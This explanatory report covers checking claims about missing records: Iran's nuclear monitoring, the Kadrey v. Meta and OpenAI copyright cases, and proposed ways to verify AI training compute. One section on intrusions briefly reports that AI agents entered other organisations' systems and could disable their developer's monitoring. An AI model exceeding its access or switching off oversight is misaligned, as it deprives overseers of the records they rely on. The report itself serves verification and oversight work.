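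In June 2022 Iran removed most of the remaining surveillance equipment the IAEA had installed under the 2015 deal. By May 2025 the IAEA was reporting that it had lost "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record from one inspection to the next, about Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, some main centrifuge parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. It said it would not be possible to restore this knowledge.

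Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. The IAEA estimated that on the day the attacks began, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade. In November, the agency reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about the nuclear material at the bombed sites.

Inspectors had measured the uranium before the attack, so if Iran lets them in, they can weigh what remains and compare it with the earlier figure. They have no such figure for the centrifuge parts that Iran made after 2021, so even if they counted every machine Iran showed them, they would not know how many it had built.

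## Testing claims about missing logs at AI companies

The IAEA's footage from Karaj disappeared after an explosion, but logs at an AI company usually disappear because a program deletes them on schedule or an engineer shuts down a rented machine. An innocent explanation is therefore often believable, which also makes it a convenient excuse. But computers keep traces of changes to their files and settings, and suppliers keep bills, so a verifier can often work out when a log disappeared even if nobody can recover its contents.

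### How logs disappear and what they leave behind

In some cases nobody ever switched the log on. Logging takes up storage and can slow a system down, so engineers often log only what they expect to need. The configuration file, which holds the system's settings, should then show that logging was off at the time. Software companies usually keep old versions of these files and record who made each change and when. A verifier can use this history to check whether logging had been off for years or somebody switched it off shortly before the event.

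If a system overwrites old log entries on a schedule, its configuration file should give the retention period, and every server that follows the same rule should have lost entries of the same age.

A person can also delete a log, on their own initiative or on orders. If the entries are numbered consecutively, this may leave a gap in the middle of the series, whereas a scheduled deletion removes the oldest entries first. The deletion command may remain in the computer's command history. Permanently shutting down a rented virtual machine usually erases its disk and logs, but the provider's bill should still show how long the machine ran and how much data it sent.

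Storage records can help to distinguish these cases. Suppose a system writes two gigabytes of logs a day and keeps them for 30 days.

| What happened | Storage that the logs take up |
|---|---|
| Nobody switched logging on | About zero throughout |
| The system deletes entries after 30 days | Rises to 60 gigabytes in the first month, then stays level |
| Somebody deletes everything on day 50 | Drops from 60 gigabytes to zero in a day, then rises again |

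Deleting one day's entries would free only two gigabytes, which normal variation could hide. A monthly bill may also average out a sudden drop, so daily figures are better. Backups may contain the deleted entries, but most companies delete old backups too, so a verifier who waits a year may find none.

An earlier copy is the best evidence of what somebody removed from a set of records. In 2017 a whistleblower gave the World Anti-Doping Agency a copy of the results database of Moscow's anti-doping laboratory, and in January 2019 the agency's experts went to the laboratory and copied the official version. Hundreds of suspicious test results in the leaked copy were missing from the official one. Investigators found that someone had deleted some of the data in the weeks before the experts copied it, and had set computer clocks back to make the database look unchanged since 2015. Someone had also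 planted messages that incriminated the laboratory's former director, who had exposed the doping scheme. Investigators also need traces from the original disks, because a leaked copy may be doctored. Iran said this of the archive that Israel took.

### Meta's missing upload logs

No such copy has emerged in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a California lawsuit that shows how hard it is to test a claim about missing logs even with a court's help. According to the US Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, thirteen authors sued Meta after it copied their books from "shadow libraries", websites that offer pirated books, to train its AI models. In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that the training was fair use, a lawful use that needs no permission, but left open whether Meta had also distributed the books.

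That question arises because of BitTorrent, a system for sharing large files. It divides a file into pieces, and people downloading the file also upload pieces to each other, which is called leeching. Continuing to upload after the download is complete is called seeding. Meta's *Reply in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) says the authors suing the company accept that it ran a script to prevent seeding. The dispute is about uploads during leeching, and a log of uploads would do much to settle it.

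*Plaintiffs' Summary Judgment Reply and Opposition to Meta Summary Judgment* (2025) says that Meta kept detailed indexes of the works it downloaded but no logs of the pieces it uploaded. It describes two losses. In early 2023, Meta torrented a copy of the LibGen library to its development servers, whose logs it kept for one year. Meta's witness testified that nobody had located those logs because they were outside the retention period, and that Meta could have prevented them from being overwritten but did not. For downloads in 2024, Meta rented virtual machines from Amazon Web Services and later destroyed them.

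The authors suing Meta call this spoliation, the legal term for destroying or failing to keep evidence that a party had a duty to preserve. Meta has denied that any took place. In the July 2025 *Joint Case Management Statement*, signed by Ghajar for Meta and Panuccio for the authors, Meta says there are no open preservation issues. The authors reply that Meta relied on an order about electronic evidence but left out the part that covers this kind of data.

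Even if the one-year rule is genuine, the dates show that it doesn't settle the matter. The authors sued on 7 July 2023. Under the rule, a log entry from March 2023 would have survived until March 2024, so Meta had about eight months after the lawsuit began to save it. Shutting down the AWS machines is easier to explain as routine, because customers pay for rented machines for as long as they run, but the 2024 downloads took place after the lawsuit began.

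Meta could say that it had no reason to expect upload logs to matter, since the lawsuit was at first about training. The plaintiffs could answer that they had no way of knowing about the uploads. In January 2025, the court let them add a claim about uploading, and its *Order* observed that the earlier reference to torrenting had indicated that Meta was not uploading.

A verifier could test the retention rule further, because older logs survive. In the week of a hearing on 1 May 2025, Meta handed over torrenting logs from 2022, nearly 80,000 documents once uncompressed. A one-year rule that applied to every system would have deleted those first. The 2022 logs probably came from another system with a longer retention period, but a verifier would need the settings of both systems to be sure. The witness's answer, as reported, also combined a failed search with a general rule. A record showing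 that the deletion program ran on those particular servers would be better evidence.

### What Amazon's bills could settle

Amazon still had a record of the data that passed through the lost machines. Meta's expert, Barbara Frederiksen-Cross, used AWS cost and usage data to estimate uploads from April to July 2024. According to TorrentFreak's *Meta's BitTorrent Uploads of 'Pirate Library' Data Equaled 30% of Downloads*, she concluded that uploads would not have exceeded about 30% of downloads. In a later report, she put downloads at 134.6 terabytes and uploads at 40.42 terabytes, or 30.0% of downloads.

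The billing data is good evidence of volume because Amazon had no stake in the lawsuit and needed the figures to charge its customer. The estimate is an upper limit, probably because a bill counts everything a machine sends, including messages that contain no part of a book. Analysts can still misread billing data. The expert first put the downloads at 267.4 terabytes, almost twice the corrected figure, because she counted some data more than once.

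Infobae's *Un juez obligó a Meta a revelar qué ejecutivos aprobaron piratear libros* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that Meta downloaded about 116.3 terabytes from two shadow libraries between 2022 and 2024. This seems inconsistent with the bills, which show more than that for a few months of 2024. The two figures must measure different things. For example, a bill counts a file each time a machine downloads it, while an inventory of files may count it only once.

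The bills don't list titles, so they can't show whether the 40 terabytes included any of the authors' books. The authors' expert, David Choffnes, used a statistical model to estimate the chance that Meta had uploaded at least one piece of the authors' works, and put it at "greater than 99.99999%". Frederiksen-Cross replied that the model was unsuitable and "grossly inflates the probability of distribution".

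A simplified calculation, not Choffnes's own, shows how such a high figure can arise. BitTorrent sends data in blocks of about 16 kilobytes, so a one-megabyte e-book has about 60 blocks. If Meta uploaded each block with probability 0.3, independently of the others, the chance that it uploaded none of them would be 0.7^60, or about one in two billion.

The weak point, as in the calculations about empty searches, is the assumption of independence. A torrent is a bundle of files that users share. It may contain many books, and other users may want some torrents and ignore the rest. Suppose all of Meta's uploads came from a tenth of the torrents, with each piece uploaded about three times. The bill would be the same, but a given book would have only about a 10% chance of having been uploaded. The chance that Meta uploaded from at least one torrent containing the authors' books would be 10% if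 the books were all in one torrent, but 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%, if they were spread over 20.

The billing data make it likely that Meta uploaded part of some author's book. The probability depends on where the books were stored and which torrents attracted other users. The experts also disagreed about how easily others could connect to Meta's machines. Meta's firewall blocked connections from unknown users, but Choffnes thought a BitTorrent feature might bypass the firewall. Knowing how many other users were in each torrent at the time would be more useful than a more detailed statistical model.

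There are no comparable bills for early 2023, and the paper says that nobody will ever be able to reconstruct those uploads, which may be too pessimistic. Internet providers may have kept traffic totals. The operator of the virtual private network that Meta used, according to the paper, to hide its activity may also have kept records. At best, these sources could give another figure for the volume uploaded.

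Outsiders who watch BitTorrent can record which files a user shares. Strike 3 Holdings, a producer of adult films, monitors BitTorrent networks for pirated copies of its work. Mondaq's *From Pillow Talk To Court Talk* reports the company's allegation that 47 internet addresses belonging to Meta torrented nearly 2,400 of its films between 2018 and 2025. Meta says the pattern looks more like personal use by individuals. The judge allowed the case to proceed in June 2026 without deciding who was right. Similar monitoring could have identified particular books if anyone had been watching for them.

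### The fight over billing periods and search terms

The authors had asked for documents on Meta's torrenting since January 2022, including invoices from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Meta supplied invoices and data-transfer logs for April to October 2024, the only period in which it said it had torrented through AWS. The authors wanted records for the other years too, so that they could check Meta's statement and compare data transfers in the torrenting months with those in ordinary months.

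Comparing a company's outbound traffic with its normal level is a useful test. If its machines normally send out 5 terabytes a month and send 20 in a month of torrenting, about 15 terabytes need an explanation. An unexplained peak in an earlier year would suggest torrenting that the company had not declared.

Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson refused the plaintiffs' request for Meta's AWS invoices in general in a *Discovery Order* (2025) issued on 1 August by the US District Court for the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs read the semicolons in their written request as separating three demands, the last of them for AWS invoices of any kind. Hixson held that the invoices were only one example of the documents about torrenting that the plaintiffs had requested. If Meta had used AWS to torrent only from April to October 2024, it had to produce invoices only for those months, and the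 plaintiffs had offered no evidence of a longer period.

This was a reasonable reading of the wording, but it left Meta's statement about the dates untested, because the missing invoices were the obvious way to test it. A verifier who wants a baseline should request specific ordinary months and explain what the comparison is for.

Later evidence suggests that the dates deserved checking. PayAuthors' *Meta's torrenting witness, now public* (2026) summarises James Beldock's August 2026 testimony on Meta's behalf. He said Meta did not know how much data it had uploaded and that its expert would estimate the amount from AWS billing and "EMR logs". EMR is probably Amazon's data-processing service. PayAuthors says Meta has EMR logs for downloads that an employee, Stephen Roller, made in October 2022. If EMR is the Amazon service and PayAuthors is right about the logs, Meta was torrenting on Amazon's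 machines 18 months before the period that the order assumed.

Hixson ruled for the authors on the other half of the dispute. Meta had applied their proposed search terms only to the files of four additional employees, and Hixson ordered it to search the files of the 15 original custodians as well. The terms combined "torrent", "torent" (a misspelling) or "leech" with the name of a library or a general word such as "file". They did not include "seed" or "upload", so the search would have missed a message that used only those words.

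That risk was real. A later search using court-ordered terms found a complaint from Jelmer Van Der Linde, an employee who in early 2024 refused to torrent a library because it "will mean seeding while download is in progress". The authors describe the complaint in the June 2026 *Joint Case Management Statement*, signed by Morton for Meta and Pritt for the authors. Meta disputes how the authors characterise the documents.

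Meta had argued that uploading was an inherent part of using BitTorrent, so the plaintiffs in three related cases also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how those companies had torrented similar libraries. Van der Sar reports in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense* that a magistrate judge refused the request. The answers might have shown whether uploading was avoidable, but not how much Meta uploaded.

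### Records that turned up late

Fact-finding in the case officially ended in December 2024. Meta has kept finding or disclosing relevant records since then.

| Date | What emerged |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | About 18,000 documents that a contractor had set aside by mistake |
| Around 1 May 2025 | Torrenting logs from 2022 |
| October 2025 | Confirmation that a former contractor had torrented files |
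| November 2025 | Roller's downloads from LibGen, at least 40 terabytes according to the authors |
| January 2026 | Documents that the authors say show another former employee torrenting in 2023 |
| September 2026 | AWS server logs for two employees |

Meta (2025) told the judge about the first group the day after it learned of the mistake. *Plaintiffs' Administrative Motion for Leave* (Pritt, 2026) attributes the discovery of the contractor to Strike 3's monitoring. Meta declined to search the contractor's files because it believed he had torrented for personal use. Roller had earlier testified that he did not recall downloading LibGen while at Meta. He may have forgotten, though that seems unlikely given that the download was 40 terabytes. His case shows why a witness's failure to remember is weak evidence that something didn't happen.

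The plaintiffs argue that the late disclosures justify more searches. Pritt's motion says that Meta has produced logs for only about 3.9 terabytes of the torrenting by one employee, Guillaume Lample, and none that link downloads in September 2022 to any individual. It also alleges that a former director advised an employee to rename files or folders to conceal the torrenting.

The court has not always sympathised with the authors. In November 2025 Judge Chhabria told their lawyers that their side was the primary reason the record might be incomplete, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Wary of Authors' Bid for More Meta Records in AI Lawsuit* (2025). ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Chhabria grants stipulated extension to schedule in Kadrey v Meta* (2025) reports that he extended the schedule the same month because Meta had found more evidence of torrenting. Meta's lawyer, Hartnett (2026),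 points out in a letter that the authors had repeatedly told the court they needed no more fact-finding about distribution. In a related lawsuit by the publisher Entrepreneur Media, the two sides said in their May *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026) that they knew of no dispute about preserving evidence that needed the court's attention.

The late finds greatly weaken any statement that Meta looked for a log and could not locate it, because several of its earlier searches had missed important material. They matter less for the logs from early 2023, since Meta gives a specific reason for those being gone. The late finds also don't show that Meta hid anything. Some of them hurt its case, and a company determined to conceal them could have kept quiet.

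### Getting Meta to say what it deleted

By the autumn of 2026 the dispute had moved to command histories, the files that record the commands someone types on a computer. These files could show which BitTorrent settings an engineer chose, and perhaps whether he limited uploads. PayAuthors' *Authors say Meta has produced no server command logs from its torrenting* (2026) summarises a joint report to the court on 6 October. The authors said the court had twice ordered Meta to produce the files and that Meta had produced none from its servers. They asked for a search of all computers and backups belonging to six named employees, and for a written statement of whether and when Meta had deleted any of the files.

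Meta answered that it had searched the available devices and backups of four of the six employees, was finishing the fifth's and would search the sixth's. It said it had not found command histories for the cloud downloads but had produced other logs showing the commands. It added that it was still searching its servers and that the orders did not require a written explanation. The court had not yet ruled on the request.

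For a verifier, the written explanation is the most useful part of the request, though Meta may be right about the orders. If Meta says that a named machine was shut down on a named date, a verifier can compare that statement with Amazon's bill, and if the machine was still running a week later, the statement is wrong. A verifier can't test an answer like "still searching." The substitute logs are worth having too, although someone would need to check that they cover all the commands.

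On 19 October Hixson ordered Meta to answer some related questions. The plaintiffs in three of the cases had asked about nine terabytes of shadow-library data that Meta deleted on or about 13 July 2023, six days after the authors sued. According to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026), Meta must explain how it acquired the data. The timing of the deletion looks bad, but an engineer may have scheduled it weeks earlier. A work ticket or message from June would support that explanation, as would evidence that the engineer deleted unrelated old datasets on the same day. Storage records could confirm how much data was deleted.

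The order also covers the lack of a record of who made the decisions. Meta said it could not identify anyone who had "formally" approved the use of BitTorrent, because engineers had made technical choices by consensus. Hixson replied that Meta must name everyone who took part in any group decision. This is a practical way to handle a claim that no approval was written down, because each of those people can be questioned.

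Infobae quotes an entry from one of Meta's internal notebooks that records a decision not to use torrents for one download, because sharing the content with outsiders would not be legally acceptable. This suggests that engineers did write down some of their choices, so a verifier should check the same notebooks for decisions to use torrents.

The authors suing Meta also have to wait to appeal the ruling on training, according to Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). Under the schedule the parties gave in June, the court will hear arguments on the uploading claims on 25 February 2027.

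### OpenAI's chat logs and deleted books

Lawsuits against OpenAI in New York raised a different problem, because the logs came from a running service and users could delete them. News publishers, including the *New York Times*, wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. OpenAI normally removed a conversation within 30 days of a user deleting it. The publishers argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall were especially likely to delete their conversations.

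On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, including those users had asked it to remove. OpenAI objected that this broke its privacy promises to people not involved in the lawsuit. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but it kept the data it had already set aside. The order prevented further losses but could not restore lost conversations from earlier years.

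The two sides then argued over a sample of OpenAI's tens of billions of stored conversations. OpenAI agreed to a sample of 20 million, while the publishers had wanted 120 million. OpenAI later proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work, saying that more than 99.99% were irrelevant. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million after removing details that could identify users. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. He accepted that users had a privacy interest, but thought the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a secrecy order protected it well enough. He also noted that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose calls are secretly recorded.

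Producing the whole sample lets the publishers test for reproductions that OpenAI's search terms would have missed. If a random sample of 20 million conversations contained no copied article, the publishers could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about one in 6.7 million of the stored conversations did. But the sample can't include conversations that users had already deleted. If users had deleted half of the conversations that copied an article and a tenth of the rest, the rate of copying in the sample would be only about 56% of the rate before the deletions.

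Verifiers, too, should take the privacy objection seriously. Removing names and addresses from logs doesn't remove everything personal that people typed. A verifier who needs only a count could ask a neutral party to search the logs and report the number.

Authors suing OpenAI were more interested in two collections of books, Books1 and Books2, that it had used to train earlier models. OpenAI deleted both in 2022, before the lawsuits. It first said it deleted them because it had stopped using them, then argued that its reasons were confidential legal advice. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over internal messages about the deletion. OpenAI said it disagreed with the ruling.

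Nobody disputes that the collections existed. OpenAI listed them in its 2020 paper on GPT-3, an early language model, and gave their sizes as 12 billion and 55 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Like Amazon's bills, those figures show the volume of text but not the titles. The internal messages could show why OpenAI deleted the books. A company may delete unused data to save space, to reduce its legal risk or for both reasons. But even proof of a bad motive would not show which books were in the files. That would take another source, such as an index, a backup or the download records.

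### Comparing two sides' logs of an intrusion

When an AI agent enters another organisation's systems, both organisations may have logs of it. This gives investigators a possible second source of records, which the authors suing Meta lacked. Hugging Face, for example, reconstructed what OpenAI's agents did in its systems in July 2026. Investigators could check the three cases Anthropic found in its own test runs by asking the organisations its models had entered.

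Investigators can match the victim's logs to the developer's transcripts by time and by request. Suppose the victim's logs show 10,000 requests from an agent and the developer's transcripts contain only 9,400 of them. The transcripts are then incomplete. If the 600 missing requests all fall within one hour, investigators should ask what happened to the developer's logging in that hour. If they are scattered, dropped entries or badly set clocks are more likely.

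The comparison covers only traffic between the two organisations, because an agent's actions inside the developer's own network would leave nothing in the victim's logs. If the agent disabled monitoring there, as OpenAI reportedly found its agents could, an employee may truthfully say that nobody deleted a log and still be unable to produce one. Investigators could look for the change in the monitoring settings, or for computing time unaccounted for in the surviving transcripts.

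The developer's records are harder to get. Redacted messages, such as those California says it received from OpenAI, are hard to match with the victim's logs if the redactions cover the times, the order of events or the identity of each agent. A developer could often provide those details without revealing the messages' contents, and the state could then check them against the logs.

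## Checking AI training when the records are incomplete

When a developer trains a model in its own data centre, nobody else has a second set of records, whereas the victim of an intrusion may have its own logs. If the developer says its logs or checkpoints are gone, a verifier has to work out what the chips did from the electricity they used, the data they sent and whatever the developer saved. Researchers have suggested several ways to do this, but most are still only proposals. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged that the vast majority of the approaches they reviewed needed years of research and development. Since then, researchers have tested a few of them on single chips and small models.

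### Accounting for computation

Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, which applies the idea of a material balance to computation. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier checks the entries, and the developer shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden training run.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and runs them for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Chips never reach their maximum speed because they wait for data and for each other. The share they do reach is their utilisation. At 40% utilisation, the total is

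10,000 × 10^15 × 7.8 million × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 operations

The verifier can estimate the computation used in the declared training run from the model's size and the number of training tokens. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter per token. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 9.6 trillion tokens therefore needs about 2.3 × 10^25 operations. If the developer declares only that run, about 8 × 10^24 operations, or 26% of the total, are unexplained. The developer says the chips were idle for the rest of the time and that nobody logged idle time.

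At 30% utilisation, however, the total falls to 2.3 × 10^25 and the gap disappears. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, and that there is no simple way to deduce it from outside measurements. The verifier therefore can't treat the gap as a sign of a hidden run until it knows the declared run's utilisation.

The low-utilisation explanation also conflicts with what the developer said. The declared run would have left the chips idle for the equivalent of 23 days at 40% utilisation, but would have kept them busy almost the whole time at 30%. The table compares these possibilities with an undeclared run, assuming that a chip draws 700 watts when working and 100 when idle.

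| What happened | Chip-hours in use | Idle chip-hours | Electricity for the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared run at 40%, then idle | 16.0 million | 5.6 million | 11.8 GWh |
| Declared run at 30% | 21.3 million | 0.3 million | 14.9 GWh |
| Declared run at 40% and an undeclared run | 21.6 million | None | 15.1 GWh |

If the chips were idle as the developer says, they used about a fifth less electricity than in the other two cases. The electricity company should have a record of the electricity used, even if the developer logged nothing. The bill also covers cooling and other equipment, so Baker and colleagues suggest counting chip-hours with a meter on each server's power supply.

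A verifier can't use electricity consumption to tell a slow declared run from an undeclared one, because the chips are busy either way. To tell them apart, the verifier needs the time between two dated checkpoints of the declared run. If 1% of the training took place between them, the chips performed 2.3 × 10^23 operations, which would take 16 hours at 40% utilisation and 21 hours at 30%. With several pairs of checkpoints from different weeks, the verifier could determine the run's overall utilisation.

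If the dates are missing too, the verifier can run a short stretch of the training on the same chips and time it. But this measures how fast the program runs now, and the engineers may have used the chips less efficiently at the time. Baker and colleagues warn that a verifier who assumes high efficiency may wrongly accuse an honest developer of having unexplained computation.

Hardware failures could also explain the gap. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) estimates one unexpected failure per 50,000 chip-hours, based on figures from Meta's training of Llama 3. At that rate, the developer would have had about 430 failures in 90 days. If each one stopped all the chips for about 80 minutes, the lost time would account for the whole gap, and a power meter would have recorded several hundred short dips. The gap would also disappear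 if half the chips had gone into service 47 days late, which the supplier's delivery records could confirm.

How much the gap matters depends on the rule the verifier is enforcing. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a violation becomes possible. If the threshold is 10^25 operations, the unexplained 8 × 10^24 are too few for a violation and the missing logs matter little, but if it is 10^24, the gap leaves room for eight forbidden runs. The verifier should also add up the gaps from successive periods and from the developer's other data centres, because a single run can span several periods or sites.

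### What power measurements can show

More frequent power measurements can also reveal what kind of work a chip was doing. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a common AI chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of activity. Their software distinguished training, inference (using a finished model to answer requests) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. Training stood out mainly because the chip regularly updates the model's parameters, which it doesn't do during inference.

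Chips also measure their own power use, but the operator controls the software that reads those measurements, so Gargiulo and Kulp think a verifier can't rely on them alone. A probe owned by the verifier avoids this problem, but somebody has to install and guard it.

A later experiment on the same type of chip suggests a way to check the invented developer's claim about idle time. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the chip's supply current when it was idle, when it was reading prompts and when it was generating answers. He then had a program raise an alarm whenever the current looked different from all three. The program raised one false alarm in more than eight hours of idle time on the test day, and it flagged all the ordinary training he tested it on. A verifier that measured the current this way would have its own record of when the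 chip was idle, so it would not need the developer's.

An alarm means only that the chip did something other than the declared work. Non-AI calculations kept Kimpson's monitor in alarm almost constantly. He compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to investigate but doesn't prove a violation. The current also varies from day to day. When he used a few minutes of one day's recordings as the standard, the program flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. His model had 168 million parameters, less than 1/2,000 the size of the one in the example, and he ran his tests on only one chip.

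Metering the power supply to a whole building would be easier. In large training runs, the chips alternate about once a second between intense computation and exchanging results, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular cycle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, calculate that a meter taking two readings a second could detect at least 96% of training runs in five minutes, with false alarms 1% of the time. They tested this only on simulated data. Their method detects the cycle, so other equipment whose power use rises and falls at a similar rate would also set it off.

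*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same three researchers, derives an upper limit on the amount of undeclared computation consistent with a power record. According to Kimpson, the limit becomes much tighter if the verifier can also re-run the declared work.

A probe can't measure what the chips did before it was installed, so a verifier who arrives after the event has to rely on whatever readings the electricity company and the building's own meters stored. Hourly readings may show when the chips were idle, but they are far too infrequent to reveal a cycle that lasts one second.

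### Counting chips and reading their memory

The total in the accounting example depends on the number of chips. If the developer has 1,000 more than it declared, the verifier has overlooked about 3 × 10^24 operations. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them into the data centres. They also discuss chips that report their own location, but these would probably need better protection against tampering. If the developer has lost its purchase records, the chipmaker and the distributor may still have records of the sales.

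Counting chips doesn't show what they were used for. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model parameters held in their memory, or a short code calculated from the snapshot. Inspectors would collect these from a random sample of chips and check that each one matched a training run the developer had declared. If a snapshot matched no declared run, the developer would have to explain it, even if no other records from that time existed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still classes this approach as requiring research and development.

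The number of chips to inspect depends on what share the developer misused, and the calculation is the same as for a random sample of unread files. If the developer misused 1% of its chips, a random sample of about 298 has a 95% chance of including at least one misused chip, because 0.99^298 is about 0.05. The sample size is almost the same for 10,000 chips as for a million.

But inspectors can sample a misused chip and still miss the misuse if the chip has overwritten its snapshots. If only half of the misused chips still hold evidence, the chance of detection with 298 chips drops to 78%, and inspectors would need about 600 to get back to 95%. If every chip deletes its snapshots after 30 days and the inspectors arrive on day 90, a larger sample won't help. Inspectors should find out how long the chips keep snapshots before deciding how many to inspect.

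In the accounting example, the developer would be much easier to catch. An undeclared run that explained the whole gap would have used 26% of the chip-hours. If it had occupied 26% of the chips for the entire 90 days, a sample of ten chips would have about a 95% chance of including at least one that was used in the run. If it had used all the chips for 23 days, sampling any single chip would be enough, provided its snapshots went back to those days.

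### Re-running part of the training

A verifier can test a declared training run by repeating randomly chosen parts of it, since repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original. For each part, the verifier loads a checkpoint, trains on the same data in the same order with the same settings, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Researchers proposed this method in 2021 as "proof of learning", and Shavit adapted it to check compliance with rules on large training runs.

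Even an honest run may not repeat exactly. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. With three-digit rounding, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and then the total rounds to 101. Large clusters don't always add in the same order. *OVIG* (2026), which proposes a way to audit training, accepts that honest runs on different hardware can produce different numbers. *SciCheck* (2026) deals with this by comparing the mismatch with how far the training moved the model:

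relative error = distance between the two end points ÷ distance from start to end

If the training moved the parameters by 10 units and a repeat of it ends 0.1 units away from the saved checkpoint, the error is 1%. The verifier has to decide beforehand how much error to accept, preferably after testing some honest runs. Developers can also remove much of the variation between runs. Baker and colleagues note that Google DeepMind used fully deterministic computing systems to train its first Gemini model.

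If one checkpoint is missing, the verifier can start from the one before it and repeat the training up to the one after. Suppose the developer in the example saved 1,000 checkpoints. Repeating the training between two consecutive checkpoints would take 1,000 chips about 16 hours at 40% utilisation. With one checkpoint missing, it would take about 32 hours, and the verifier would also recreate the lost checkpoint. With 100 missing in a row, it would take about 67 days. The training data are harder to replace, because the verifier cannot repeat the training if nobody knows which examples the model saw, or in what order.

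The developer shouldn't benefit when the records for a randomly chosen stretch of the training run are unavailable. If the verifier picks 30 stretches and the developer can't produce records for six of them, the verifier has checked only 24, and perhaps a fifth of the run can't be checked. Replacing the six with stretches for which the developer does have records would hide this problem.

*SciCheck* uses a rule under which most checkpoints are meant to be deleted. The person training the model first records a code that commits them to all the checkpoints from one pass through the data. A random draw, using a number that did not exist when they made the commitment, then selects which stretches to keep, and they can delete the rest. If they later say that an undrawn checkpoint no longer exists, they are only saying that they followed the rules. But nobody can directly re-run that part of the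 training if a new question comes up about it.

Repeating a declared run also can't show that the chips did nothing else, so the verifier still needs the computing balance.

### Testing which data the model learned from

If the developer has lost the list of training data, the model may still contain evidence of what was on it. In 2023 Choi and colleagues developed tests for what they called proof of training data. One test relies on models' tendency to memorise the data they were most recently trained on. The verifier measures how well a checkpoint predicts the examples that the developer says it had just been trained on, compared with similar examples it was never trained on.

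Suppose the developer has lost the data list for the last week of training but says it used only public web pages. The verifier suspects it also used restricted biology papers. If the checkpoint from the end of that week predicts those papers much better than comparable papers from the same journals, the developer probably used them. If it doesn't, that is weaker evidence that the papers weren't used, since the model may have trained on them too briefly to memorise them. The verifier also needs a copy of the suspected data, so this test can't reveal a dataset the verifier hasn't thought of.

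Verifiers can also test the sequence of checkpoints. The parameters should not jump suddenly from one checkpoint to the next, and the model's performance should improve roughly as other models' did. If there is a large jump where the developer says a checkpoint is missing, verifiers have reason to ask about it, though the engineers may only have changed the training settings.

Baker and colleagues point out that researchers have done only limited experiments with these tests. The tests also rely on patterns seen in past training runs, which new training methods may not follow. For example, one test requires the developer to present the data in a random order, but in some newer methods the model produces its own data during training.

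### Measuring network traffic

Machines also send each other data during training. Baker and colleagues discuss devices that would copy a random sample of the traffic between servers, so that a verifier could compare it with the declared work. The devices would store only a sample because a busy connection would fill a one-terabyte disk in about ten seconds. Researchers have not yet solved how to work out from this traffic which program the chips ran.

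Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that would calculate a hash of all data passing between a data centre and the outside world. A hash is a short code that changes if the data is altered and can't be used to reconstruct the original. The verifier would receive only the hashes and their times, and the developer would store the data. The verifier could later pick some hashes and demand the data behind them. Checking 3,200 hashes at random would give a 96% chance of catching a developer who had misreported 0.1% of its records.

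If the developer then says the data don't exist, the hash proves that they once existed, and when. The developer could still claim to have lost them, but it couldn't say that nothing was sent. However, the hash reveals nothing about the contents, and the device would miss any work whose results stayed inside the building. Cankaya and colleagues have published a design but haven't yet demonstrated it in hardware. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

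Limiting the network could make some records unnecessary. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips closely in groups of, say, 128, with only a slow link from each group to the outside. The link could carry written answers to users but not the much larger volume of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. If inspectors had checked that these links were in place throughout the 90 days, missing logs would be less worrying because the groups could not have worked together efficiently on a large training run.

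### Making later deletions visible

Developers could keep logs in a way that makes it obvious when somebody removes an entry. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it:

hash of entry *n* = H(hash of entry *n* − 1, text of entry *n*)

Each entry in a training log can carry a hash computed from that entry and the previous entry's hash. If someone deletes entry 400 from a log of 1,000, the hashes of all the later entries no longer fit. Anyone who controls the whole log could recalculate them, so the developer should send the latest hash to an outside party every day. The outside party can't read the log from the hash, but if entry 400 is deleted after the hash is sent, the altered log won't match it.

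If the entire log disappears, the developer still can't plausibly claim that it never kept one, because the outsider holds a hash for each day. To find out what the log contained, the verifier needs a full copy. The developer could deposit an encrypted copy with a third party and give the key to someone else, so that neither could read the log alone.

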